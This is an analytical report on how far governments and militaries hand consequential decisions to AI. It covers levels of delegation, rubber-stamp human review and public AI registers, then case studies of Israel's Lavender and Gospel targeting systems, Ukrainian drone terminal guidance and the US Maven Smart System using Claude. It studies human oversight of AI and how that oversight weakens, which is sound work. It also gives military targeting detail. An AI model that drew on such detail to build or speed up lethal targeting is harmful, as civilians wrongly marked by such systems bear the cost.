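# Delegating consequential decisions to AI in government, companies and militaries: how far it has progressed

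## What delegating a decision to AI means and how to measure it

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting software do work that a person with authority used to do: finding the facts, picking out the cases that need attention, suggesting an answer, or making the final decision. Banks have scored loan applicants by computer for decades. Armed forces, governments and companies now use AI in decisions about whom to strike, whom to treat, whom to hire and what a regulation should say. These decisions are consequential because they seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health, livelihood or security, or because they are hard to undo. It is often hard to tell how much of such a decision an institution has handed over, since an official may sign every order but see only the files that a program ranked highest.

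The kind of software matters too. Older AI systems do one job, such as estimating how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these specialised systems with general-purpose AI, which can write text, produce images or operate a computer. The most capable current general-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are called frontier AI. They are built around large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and then answer, write and reason in words. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and choosing each next step itself.

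Official counts of government AI use combine older machine-learning methods with generative AI, which produces text or images. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, studied the public lists in which US agencies describe the AI they use or plan to use. In the 2025 list, older methods accounted for 70.2% of science entries, while generative AI accounted for 58.2% of information technology entries. The number of listed uses can therefore rise without frontier models playing a larger part in decisions. A general-purpose model's role can also grow without an office buying anything new, because the same model can read the file, draft the options and write the refusal letter. A reoffending score, by contrast, predicts only one outcome, and a prison service can check it against what released prisoners later do.

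### The stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of making and carrying out a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

Decisions made by institutions need to be divided slightly more finely. In a hypothetical office that decides disability benefit claims, staff gather each claimant's medical and earnings records, flag claims that look urgent, incomplete or doubtful, and propose options such as granting the claim, refusing it or asking for another medical report. An officer then chooses an option, the payments department carries it out, and an appeals unit reviews some of the finished cases.

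The office can hand over any one of these six stages and keep the rest. Software that pays approved claims carries out decisions but doesn't make them. Software that only flags claims can matter much more. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, has a model that picks out claims where approval is very likely and the medical evidence is available, so that staff can decide them quickly. Other models at the agency flag claims with a high likelihood of error for closer review. Das and colleagues point out that triage tools like these shape outcomes before any person looks at the claims, even though a person may still make each final decision.

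### Four levels of delegation

For each stage, or for the decision as a whole, an institution can stand on one of four steps:

1. The AI informs. It summarises the file or gives a score, and the officer works out what to do.
2. The AI recommends and a person decides. Nothing happens until the officer approves, an arrangement known as a human in the loop.
3. The AI acts unless a person stops it. The officer watches and can intervene: a human on the loop.
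4. The AI acts alone. People learn of the result afterwards, if at all.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, through the model of 2000, to a recent five-level scale for AI agents, on which the user's role ranges from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, adapts the 2000 model and splits the second step in two, so that the person either acts on the machine's advice or approves an action that the machine then executes. According to the same paper, most disputes about "human oversight" are about whether the term means approving each action or supervising a machine already at work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human *over*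 the loop, who sets objectives and looks at aggregate results. In any single case, this role is hard to distinguish from the fourth step.

The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such scales predict much about performance and reject the belief that they help people design or run highly automated systems. The objection is sound when people treat a level as a measure of quality, since a hospital on the second step does not necessarily make better decisions than one on the third. A level records only who has the authority to act, and a description of delegation has to begin with that. It does not record whether the person with that authority exercises it.

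### Approval without judgement

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. Even careful people who aren't overworked can do this. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI.

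Rubber-stamping has more to do with the reviewer's working conditions than with their psychology, because they lack the time, information or authority to refuse. Requiring a person to approve each decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that it will turn into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated requests for approval wear down reviewers' attention until they approve by reflex, and over the years they may lose the skill to check the work at all. This may not cause a visible failure for a long time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight". Intentionally or not, it also gives the institution a person to blame when something goes wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites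 the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone in that position, a "moral crumple zone".

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for real review, drawn from earlier work: the overseer must be able to change the outcome, be able to find out what is going on, have enough self-control to act on it, and want to do the job properly. A rule that an officer must sign meets at most part of the first requirement.

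These accounts agree, but most are arguments that draw on older research into people and automation, and few rest on measurements from working offices. They make it likely that review decays, but do not establish how fast or how far.

Software can also steer the decision of an attentive reviewer through the options it presents. If benefits software proposes only "grant" or "refuse", an officer may weigh both carefully and never think of asking for another medical report. Too many options can also do damage. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes an overload of plausible AI-generated proposals that ends in paralysis. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists some known remedies, including making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and asking them for reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. Both take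 time, which busy offices lack.

### What to count

Five measures help to assess how far a decision has been delegated to AI. The number of users measures how widely a system is used. The share of decisions that involve the AI is more relevant, if we know at which stage it is involved. For example, software that fills in the claimant's address may be used on every claim without deciding any of them.

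The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that the person in charge rejects or changes. A low rate can mean either that the software is excellent or that the reviewers are inattentive. Comparing it with the error rate, the share of recommendations that turn out wrong, helps distinguish the two. An operator who never overrides a machine with a known rate of error "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says", as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* puts it. Error rates are hard to obtain, and appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests. A better method is to add cases with known faults to the queue and count how many the reviewers find. Neither the override rate nor the error rate captures options that the software left out or cases that it never flagged.

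The last measure needs only staffing figures and a caseload:

time per decision = reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ decisions

It gives the maximum average time that reviewers can spend on a case. If that is less than the time a competent person needs, reviewers cannot give informed approval to every case, even if the rules require it.

Suppose the invented benefits office receives 200 claims a day and has ten officers, each with 400 minutes a day to review them. That allows 20 minutes per claim. Software recommends an outcome for each claim, but no recommendation takes effect until an officer approves it. If the caseload then rises to 2,000 claims a day and the staff stays the same, officers have only 2 minutes per claim. The approval rule hasn't changed, so on paper the office is still on the second step.

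Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of claims at both volumes. At the old volume, it makes 10 wrong recommendations a day. If officers with 20 minutes per claim catch eight in ten, 2 get through. At the new volume, it makes 100. If officers with 2 minutes per claim catch two in ten, 80 get through. Assuming that officers never overturn a correct recommendation, the override rate falls from 4% to 1%, which a manager could take as a sign that the software has improved. The manager could also truthfully report that officers now overturn 20 recommendations a day, up from 8. In practice, the office has moved most of the way to the third step, where the machine's answer stands unless someone happens to notice a problem.

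The fall in the catch rate is an assumption, and the real fall may be smaller. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists in a test gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of cases, whether or not they were under time pressure, though the pressure made the resulting errors larger.

The office could instead follow *Flow-by-Flow* and admit only as many claims to review as the officers can handle, which would put 1,800 claimants a day on a waiting list. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would let software act within set limits, where people can reverse or independently verify its actions, and have people check a sample properly. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, and checking a sample may not catch more errors. Ten officers can give 20 minutes each to 200 of the 2,000 claims. A random sample of that size contains 10 errors, of which they catch 8, while a quick look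 at every claim catches 20. Random sampling catches more only if hurried officers find fewer than 8 in every 100 errors. Its main advantage is that the office learns its error rate. The office could catch more errors by checking the claims where mistakes cluster, but if software chooses those claims, the office has delegated the flagging stage as well.

### Why public records do not settle the matter

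Outsiders seldom get any of these figures except the first. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems each week in early 2026, and that 46% of US workers were using general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024. The figure for workers does not distinguish those who have a chatbot tidy an email from those who have it rank job applicants. Spending is even weaker evidence of delegation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, entered computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. Outsiders cannot tell from that sum whether the computing capacity will be used to train new models, write code or screen insurance claims.

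Government registers of AI list uses, and a single use may stand for a dozen decisions a year or for millions. The US federal inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, but Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, found that 44.6% of the US entries describe systems still in development. In 2024 agencies had to state whether a system could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60% of the answers were "no". Das and colleagues report that the 2025 form dropped this question. The 2025 form also moved everyday commercial tools to a separate file, in which each agency stated whether it used such tools for each of 20 common tasks. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, but they did not have to describe the data or the oversight behind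 any particular use.

Registers in other countries are no better. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted the registers' questions into 23 fields, from the system's name to its legal basis. None covers the number of decisions, and only the US register includes a question about appeals. Two lists of the same government's systems may have little overlap. The researchers could match only nine records between the 1,507 in the Dutch national register and the 168 Dutch records in a European one. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) notes that the European Union's database of high-risk AI keeps its entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section. Canada published a register of more than 400 federal systems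 in November 2025, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) found that it is informative about technical capabilities and has little information on how officials use their discretion.

These government registers all list systems rather than the individual decisions that involved AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register of decisions, in which an institution would open a record before acting on a consequential decision. The record would name the person who decided and the people who provided the evidence, describe any challenge raised beforehand, and state whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision. The institution would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Companies and agencies that use frontier AI would also publish how often a person overruled it. Each AI agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose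 and an expiry date, because an agent keeps carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs.

Such a register would supply much of the missing evidence, but it could fail in familiar ways. Staff may record the challenge after the decision, too late to affect it. Officials worried about their reputations may choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. Three of the proposal's four authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in its adoption. Military and intelligence programmes would be the hardest to include. The proposal describes them as the least likely to keep a public record and the most likely to do irreversible harm. It would allow them to keep a record's contents secret, but never its existence.

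## Israel and Ukraine: AI that finds targets in two long wars

Armed forces keep lists of places and people to attack, and in a long war they can strike targets faster than analysts add new ones. In Gaza, Israel turned to software to find more targets. In Ukraine, soldiers usually see the target on a screen, and software helps them notice and hit it. Both countries relied on specialised systems that predate the use of frontier AI in targeting.

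### What the Israeli systems take in and put out

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. A late 2024 Washington Post investigation, based on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. These search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and give the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging around a buried rocket. A former officer told the newspaper that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", the military's store of coordinates.

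According to media reports summarised by Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel's target categories also include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The software may locate these buildings accurately, but people decided that such buildings should be targets.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, revealed the existence of the Lavender system. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system learned the characteristics of known members and then looked for them in everyone else. A book by the commander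 of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, gives examples of characteristics that such a machine could use: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often. Officers chose the score above which a person could become a target.

Human Rights Watch identified Lavender's likely method from a 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI and data science. The officer described "positive unlabeled learning", which trains an algorithm on a small group labeled as suspected militants and a large unlabeled group containing both civilians and undiscovered militants. Because nobody in the data is labeled as a civilian, the algorithm has no confirmed examples from which to learn that, say, a harmless person may also change phones often. Human Rights Watch believes the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or one built on the same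 technology.

The label "militant" was also loose. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants. A system trained on their phone records will tend to pick out other people who communicate as civilians do.

Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the phones of people already marked and alerted an officer when one of them entered a particular place, often the family home.

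### Thirty-seven thousand names and twenty seconds

Before the war, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Abraham's sources said this changed about two weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found that it was right about their Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's list, which at its peak held 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior. Officers no longer had to find out why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

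One senior officer, "B.", described spending 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day. The officer checked whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. If so, the officer could approve the bombing, subject to an examination of the expected civilian deaths. "I had zero added value as a human", B. said, "apart from being a stamp of approval."

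If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That would be only about 0.16% of Gaza's other residents, but a system that scores an entire population can be right about almost every civilian and still mark thousands of them. The 3,700 is a rough estimate of how many people were wrongly marked and does not measure deaths. It may be too low, because a sample taken at one threshold cannot give the error rate at another, and B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short. B. also said that when they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, police and civil defence staff started to appear.

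Checking that the target was male would have caught few of these mistakes because, according to B., the most common one occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The Washington Post reports that analysts took much longer, between three minutes and five hours, to vet a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender, at a centre where about 300 soldiers worked around the clock. If each soldier spent eight hours a day on vetting alone, together they could give every name three minutes in less than a day, or five hours in about 77 days. These assumptions are generous, because the soldiers had other work and the list kept changing. Still, the figures suggest that the staff had time to spend minutes rather than seconds on each name, and that the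 shortest checks reflected a decision about how much care a junior target deserved.

One of Abraham's sources defended that decision. He argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, so officers should spend their time on senior commanders and the army has to accept the machine's margin of error for the rest. B. trusted the list for another reason. Everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October, and a statistical mechanism seemed more reliable than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a real argument for using a score, but only if someone keeps measuring its error rate, and the sources describe only one sample before the sweeping approval.

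The Washington Post supports part of this account. Two people told it that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. These sources are also anonymous, and some may have spoken to both outlets. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own work on junior targets, and because vetting times varied, it is a poor estimate for Israeli strikes in general.

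Much of the killing the officers describe followed from rules people had set. Two sources told Abraham that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. Another said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the pace of attacks had dropped. Experts in law and AI warfare made the same point in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*.

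### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject these claims. In an April 2024 statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the IDF denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which a serving officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. The officer also insisted that people made the decisions.

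In a longer explanation, the IDF (2024, updated October 2026) sets out who those people are. An intelligence analyst independently examines whatever the software suggests before identifying a target, and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, with a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each attack. The IDF says that neither a person's appearance in Lavender nor the Gospel's suggestion of a building is ever enough to make them a target. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who also place the tools in a "very preliminary" part of the process.

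This does little to answer the main complaint from Abraham's officers, who said that people approved Lavender's output with hardly any examination, not that it launched attacks alone. A written procedure is weak evidence against a complaint that units stopped following such procedures or received permission to skip them. The IDF's explanation omits how long analysts spend on each suggestion and what share they reject, which would help to settle the matter.

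The later stages may also be a weaker safeguard than they look. Former officials told The Washington Post that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander reading such a report could not have known which targets needed closer review.

### What has come out since

The speed of target production is well documented, partly because the military advertised it. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it to bomb 12,000 targets, though "helped" could describe many kinds of involvement. By 10 November the total had reached 15,000 in 35 days, or about 430 a day, according to army figures cited in Ben Daniel (2026), *Israel’s leaders vowed to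 wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. That was more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. At Kohavi's rate the Gospel would have supplied only 3,500 of the 15,000, so either it ran much faster in wartime or most targets came from elsewhere, including the list that analysts had compiled before the war.

Newer disclosures have added more witness accounts than documents. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that target officers were apparently satisfied with an 80% probability. If that was the minimum score for becoming a target, it is compatible with the earlier figure of 90%, which is an average over everyone above the minimum.

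In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *Naza*, a documentary named after the Israeli military's term for expected civilian casualties. According to Screen Daily, they interviewed 24 Israeli intelligence officers and soldiers. Balmer (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, that some of them describe an AI-assisted system that drew on thousands of hacked mobile phones, and say the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, could be enough to trigger a strike. The film raises the number of witnesses well above six, but it is not a fully independent check on the original investigation. The two share a reporter, the film's interviewees are anonymous, and the directors' statement in La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026) says many of its revelations had already appeared in +972 and Local Call. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA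 documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe.

The IDF acknowledges that both tools exist and that analysts use them. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but it could not document when and where the military used any of the tools, or how far analysts combined them with other intelligence. The 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the 20 seconds still rest on anonymous testimony from officers. Their testimony is detailed and against their own interest, but nobody has published the sample or the approval logs. The number of people killed after a Lavender score remains unknown.

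### Delta and automatic detection in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta system is a shared digital map for command and control. It began as a project of Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who built drones and software for the army, and the defence ministry later took it over. The map combines reports from drone crews, scouts, sensors and allied intelligence, so a soldier with a tablet can see where enemy forces are and which friendly units are nearby. Delta mostly provides information, and a commander decides whom to send.

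Ukraine's military has far more drone footage than its people can watch, so it uses detection software, including a platform called Avengers. Developers train a model on frames in which people have labelled tanks, guns and trucks. The model then scans new video, draws a box around anything similar and attaches a category and a confidence score. An operator looks at the box and decides whether to report the object. The defence ministry said in late 2024 that Avengers was finding 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. This is a count of detections, so it may include the same truck several times.

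When detection software draws a box around a tank, the operator can look at the picture and judge whether the software is right. Operators can't check a Lavender score this way, because a photograph of a man at home doesn't show whether he belongs to an armed group. Even with detection software, an operator who relies on the boxes may not notice what the software missed.

### Guidance after the radio link fails

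Both sides use huge numbers of small attack drones, which pilots steer using live video from an onboard camera. The radio link tends to fail near the target, where jamming is strongest and the drone drops low enough for hills or buildings to block the signal, so a drone may fly for kilometres and be lost in the last few hundred metres.

With terminal guidance, a small computer on the drone flies that last stretch. The pilot finds the target and locks on to it by placing a marker over it on the screen. The software stores that patch of the image, finds it again in each new frame, measures how far it has drifted from the drone's line of flight and corrects the course. The software does this without a radio signal. The pilot can usually break off the attack until the radio link fails, after which nobody can call it off.

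*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar's 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Reuters had reported a smaller gain in July 2024, citing an official at Brave1, Ukraine's state programme for defence technology. The official said that most units hit with 30–50% of their drones and new pilots with as few as 10%, and expected about 80% with AI. The two estimates differ mainly on how often pilots hit without AI. Neither comes from a controlled trial, and the gain will be larger for a novice facing heavy jamming than for an expert on a quiet front.

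There is less data on how widely this guidance is used. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Auterion would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine's defence ministry had said it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, so the kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred. Other firms sell similar modules, and the share may have risen a good deal by late 2026, but these orders are not enough to work out by how much, or how often pilots switch the guidance on. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones on fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. The cable limits range and can snag, but the pilot keeps control until impact.

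### Where human judgement ends

The IDF says a commander judges each strike in Gaza before approving it, which would put the software on the first or second step of delegation, where it informs or recommends and people decide. The officers say nobody made the most important judgement, whether a particular man was a militant, after the army had accepted the list and someone had set the threshold. Officers still approved each attack, so the process was formally on the second step. But for a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked, it worked like the third, because the officers' check could stop an attack only if the target turned out to be a woman.

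With terminal guidance, the pilot stops making decisions at lock-on, or when the link fails, if that is later. The drone then acts alone, which is the fourth step, for a very short time. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time the tracker may switch to a similar vehicle, or a civilian may walk into view, and no one can call off the attack. However, the pilot saw and chose the target moments earlier.

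Ukraine has delegated more of the last action before the explosion, but by the officers' account of Gaza, Israel went considerably further in delegating the decision that a person or vehicle is a target at all, even though someone approved every name. Israeli officers had hours or days between a score and a strike in which they could have looked at the evidence, while a Ukrainian pilot without a link to the drone has no such opportunity. Longer lock-on distances would gradually reduce the pilot's control over what is hit, because the scene would have more time to change before impact. A drone that searches an area and picks its own target would remove the pilot's choice altogether.

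## The Maven Smart System: the US military's targeting software

Soldiers in Gaza and Ukraine used different programs to find targets, see where forces were and guide weapons. The Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the US military, handles most steps of an attack in one program. Staff use it to find a target, compare the weapons that could hit it, order the strike and look at the damage. It is a decision-support system, which means that it gathers information and proposes options, while a person formally decides.

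### From drone video to targeting

Project Maven, the programme behind the system, started in 2017 because the Pentagon had more video than its analysts could watch. Some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). At first, the software was meant only to spot vehicles and people in the video for analysts to review. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

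Marine colonel Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, wanted AI to connect intelligence with the units that fire weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts how he found a partner in the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice. Its soldiers tried out the software in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. At least 21 companies took part, and developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. When a change in the weather made a detection algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. General Michael Kurilla, who led the corps, judged the project by how efficiently it helped his troops handle targets. He later ran Central Command, which directs US operations in the Middle East.

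The name "Maven" still refers to more than the Smart System. When the Pentagon split the project in 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the computer-vision models. The models' detections are one of many feeds into the Smart System.

### One target, from sensor to damage report

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the older targeting process in six stages, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options in a given scenario. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war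 plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units that will fly the missions.

Much of the work was moving information. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to transfer detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor recalled that analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile missile launcher. The Smart System adds the picture to a map that also shows drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. A computer-vision model searches the picture and draws a yellow box around the launcher, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven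 Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration in March 2026 in which Cameron Stanley turned an object into a "detection" with three clicks, then moved it into a workflow, the sequence of tasks that leads to a strike.

An algorithm then ranks the aircraft, artillery or other forces that could hit the launcher, and an officer can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to Guardian reporting summarised by The Decoder, the software also bases its weapon recommendations partly on weapon stocks and past results against similar targets, and it evaluates the legal grounds for the strike. The officer selects an option, and the system sends the request up the chain of command. After the strike, staff use the same sensor feeds to see what it hit. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system can review the damage reports and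 produce new target lists within minutes.

A building is harder to check than a launcher. It may be on the target list because of an entry in a military database, and an image of its roof may not show who works inside. Someone has to find out whether the entry is still correct, and software that passes targets along faster does not speed up that check. An out-of-date record appears to have contributed to the US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

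Computer vision also makes mistakes with objects in plain view. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. Its success rate dropped outside deserts, which dominated its training data. The models have probably improved since then. The NGA says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven has helped with objectives including accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance, but this is much vaguer than a test result.

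The system's level of delegation varies by stage:

| Stage | What the software does | What people do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining data | Merges the feeds on one map | Choose which feeds to display | Acts alone |
| Detecting objects | Finds and labels them | Confirm or reject each label | Recommends |
| Ranking targets | Orders them by importance | Choose which to pursue | Recommends |
| Choosing a weapon | Ranks the forces that could strike | Select one | Recommends |
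| Ordering the strike | Passes the request to those who must approve it | Approve and give the order | Informs |
| Checking the damage | Gathers images and reports, proposes new targets | Judge the result and choose what to strike next | Recommends |

These ratings describe the procedure, not how carefully people follow it. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets. The table also leaves out objects the software never labels, which analysts may not have time to look for.

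The NGA has gone further in automating some of the reports that inform commanders. Frank Whitworth, speaking as the agency's director, told Breaking Defense that "no human hands" take part in producing or distributing one type of intelligence report, which carries a label saying so. A commander may still decide what to do about such a report, but no analyst has checked it first. The label is a useful safeguard that Israeli intelligence reports to senior commanders reportedly lacked.

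### What language models add

A computer-vision model can find a launcher but can't answer questions about it. With a large language model, an officer can ask in ordinary words which launchers have moved since yesterday and get an answer based on the map's data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also identify patterns over time in thousands of detections. They help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action, the military term for plans that set out which forces do what, when and by which route.

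Palantir connects these models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS reviewed unpublished company documents that describe several tools built on the platform. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants supplied with an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people who can't program build functions that call a language model. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, a slow process that involves many rules. Much of this is office work, although it can affect how soon an ally learns of a target.

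An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Such gains are easy to overstate. If software cuts an hour of searching to a minute but a lawyer still needs an hour to review the strike, the whole process takes a little over half as long as before. The official's figures would be more informative if we knew which steps they covered.

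The language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks, where Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to work. The Washington Post reported in March 2026, citing people familiar with the system, that most parts of the US military used Maven with Claude every day. Two of those people said the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance during planning for a possible attack on Iran.

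Defense One disagrees with the impression that Claude picked the targets. It describes Claude as an add-on because Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any large language model and because, according to Joshi, Claude coordinates the other modules and does not directly recommend targets. The first reason shows that Maven can work without Claude, but not that Claude contributed little once it was added. Joshi's point is stronger, but it is compatible with the Post's account if other software produced the detections and coordinates and Claude assembled them into a list when an officer asked for one.

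How much Claude influenced the choice of targets therefore depends on what produced the ranking. Claude would have had little influence if it only put another program's ranking into sentences. If it decided which of several hundred sites mattered most, it would have affected which ones the staff examined first, and perhaps which they never got to. It is unclear from public accounts which of these happened. The Pentagon has since ordered its contractors to remove Claude after a dispute over limits on its use, but other language models could do the same job.

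### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of how many staff Maven saves comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the US targeting cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began in 2003. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

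Even if the true saving was much less than a hundredfold, it would be large. But the corps was firing at practice targets, while the people in Iraq were fighting a war, and twenty years of improvements in sensors and communications would have saved staff even without AI. Probasco interviewed members of the corps, officials and contractors who had worked on the system, but does not publish the performance figures behind the comparison. The comparison also covers only speed and staffing, not how many mistakes either cell made.

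Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That may be enough time to reject a yellow box around a tractor, but it would not be enough to investigate who lives in a house.

Some decisions took far longer even in exercises. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes one in which the corps detected training equipment in North Carolina and Nevada and sent the targets to an artillery brigade and a B-52 bomber, which both used live weapons. The corps presented its ability to complete the special review for a sensitive target within two hours as an achievement. At the army's desired rate, two hours would be enough for 2,000 decisions. A commander who wants both speed and care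 has to sort the simple cases from the difficult ones, and may end up delegating that step to software too.

### Users, contracts and permanent status

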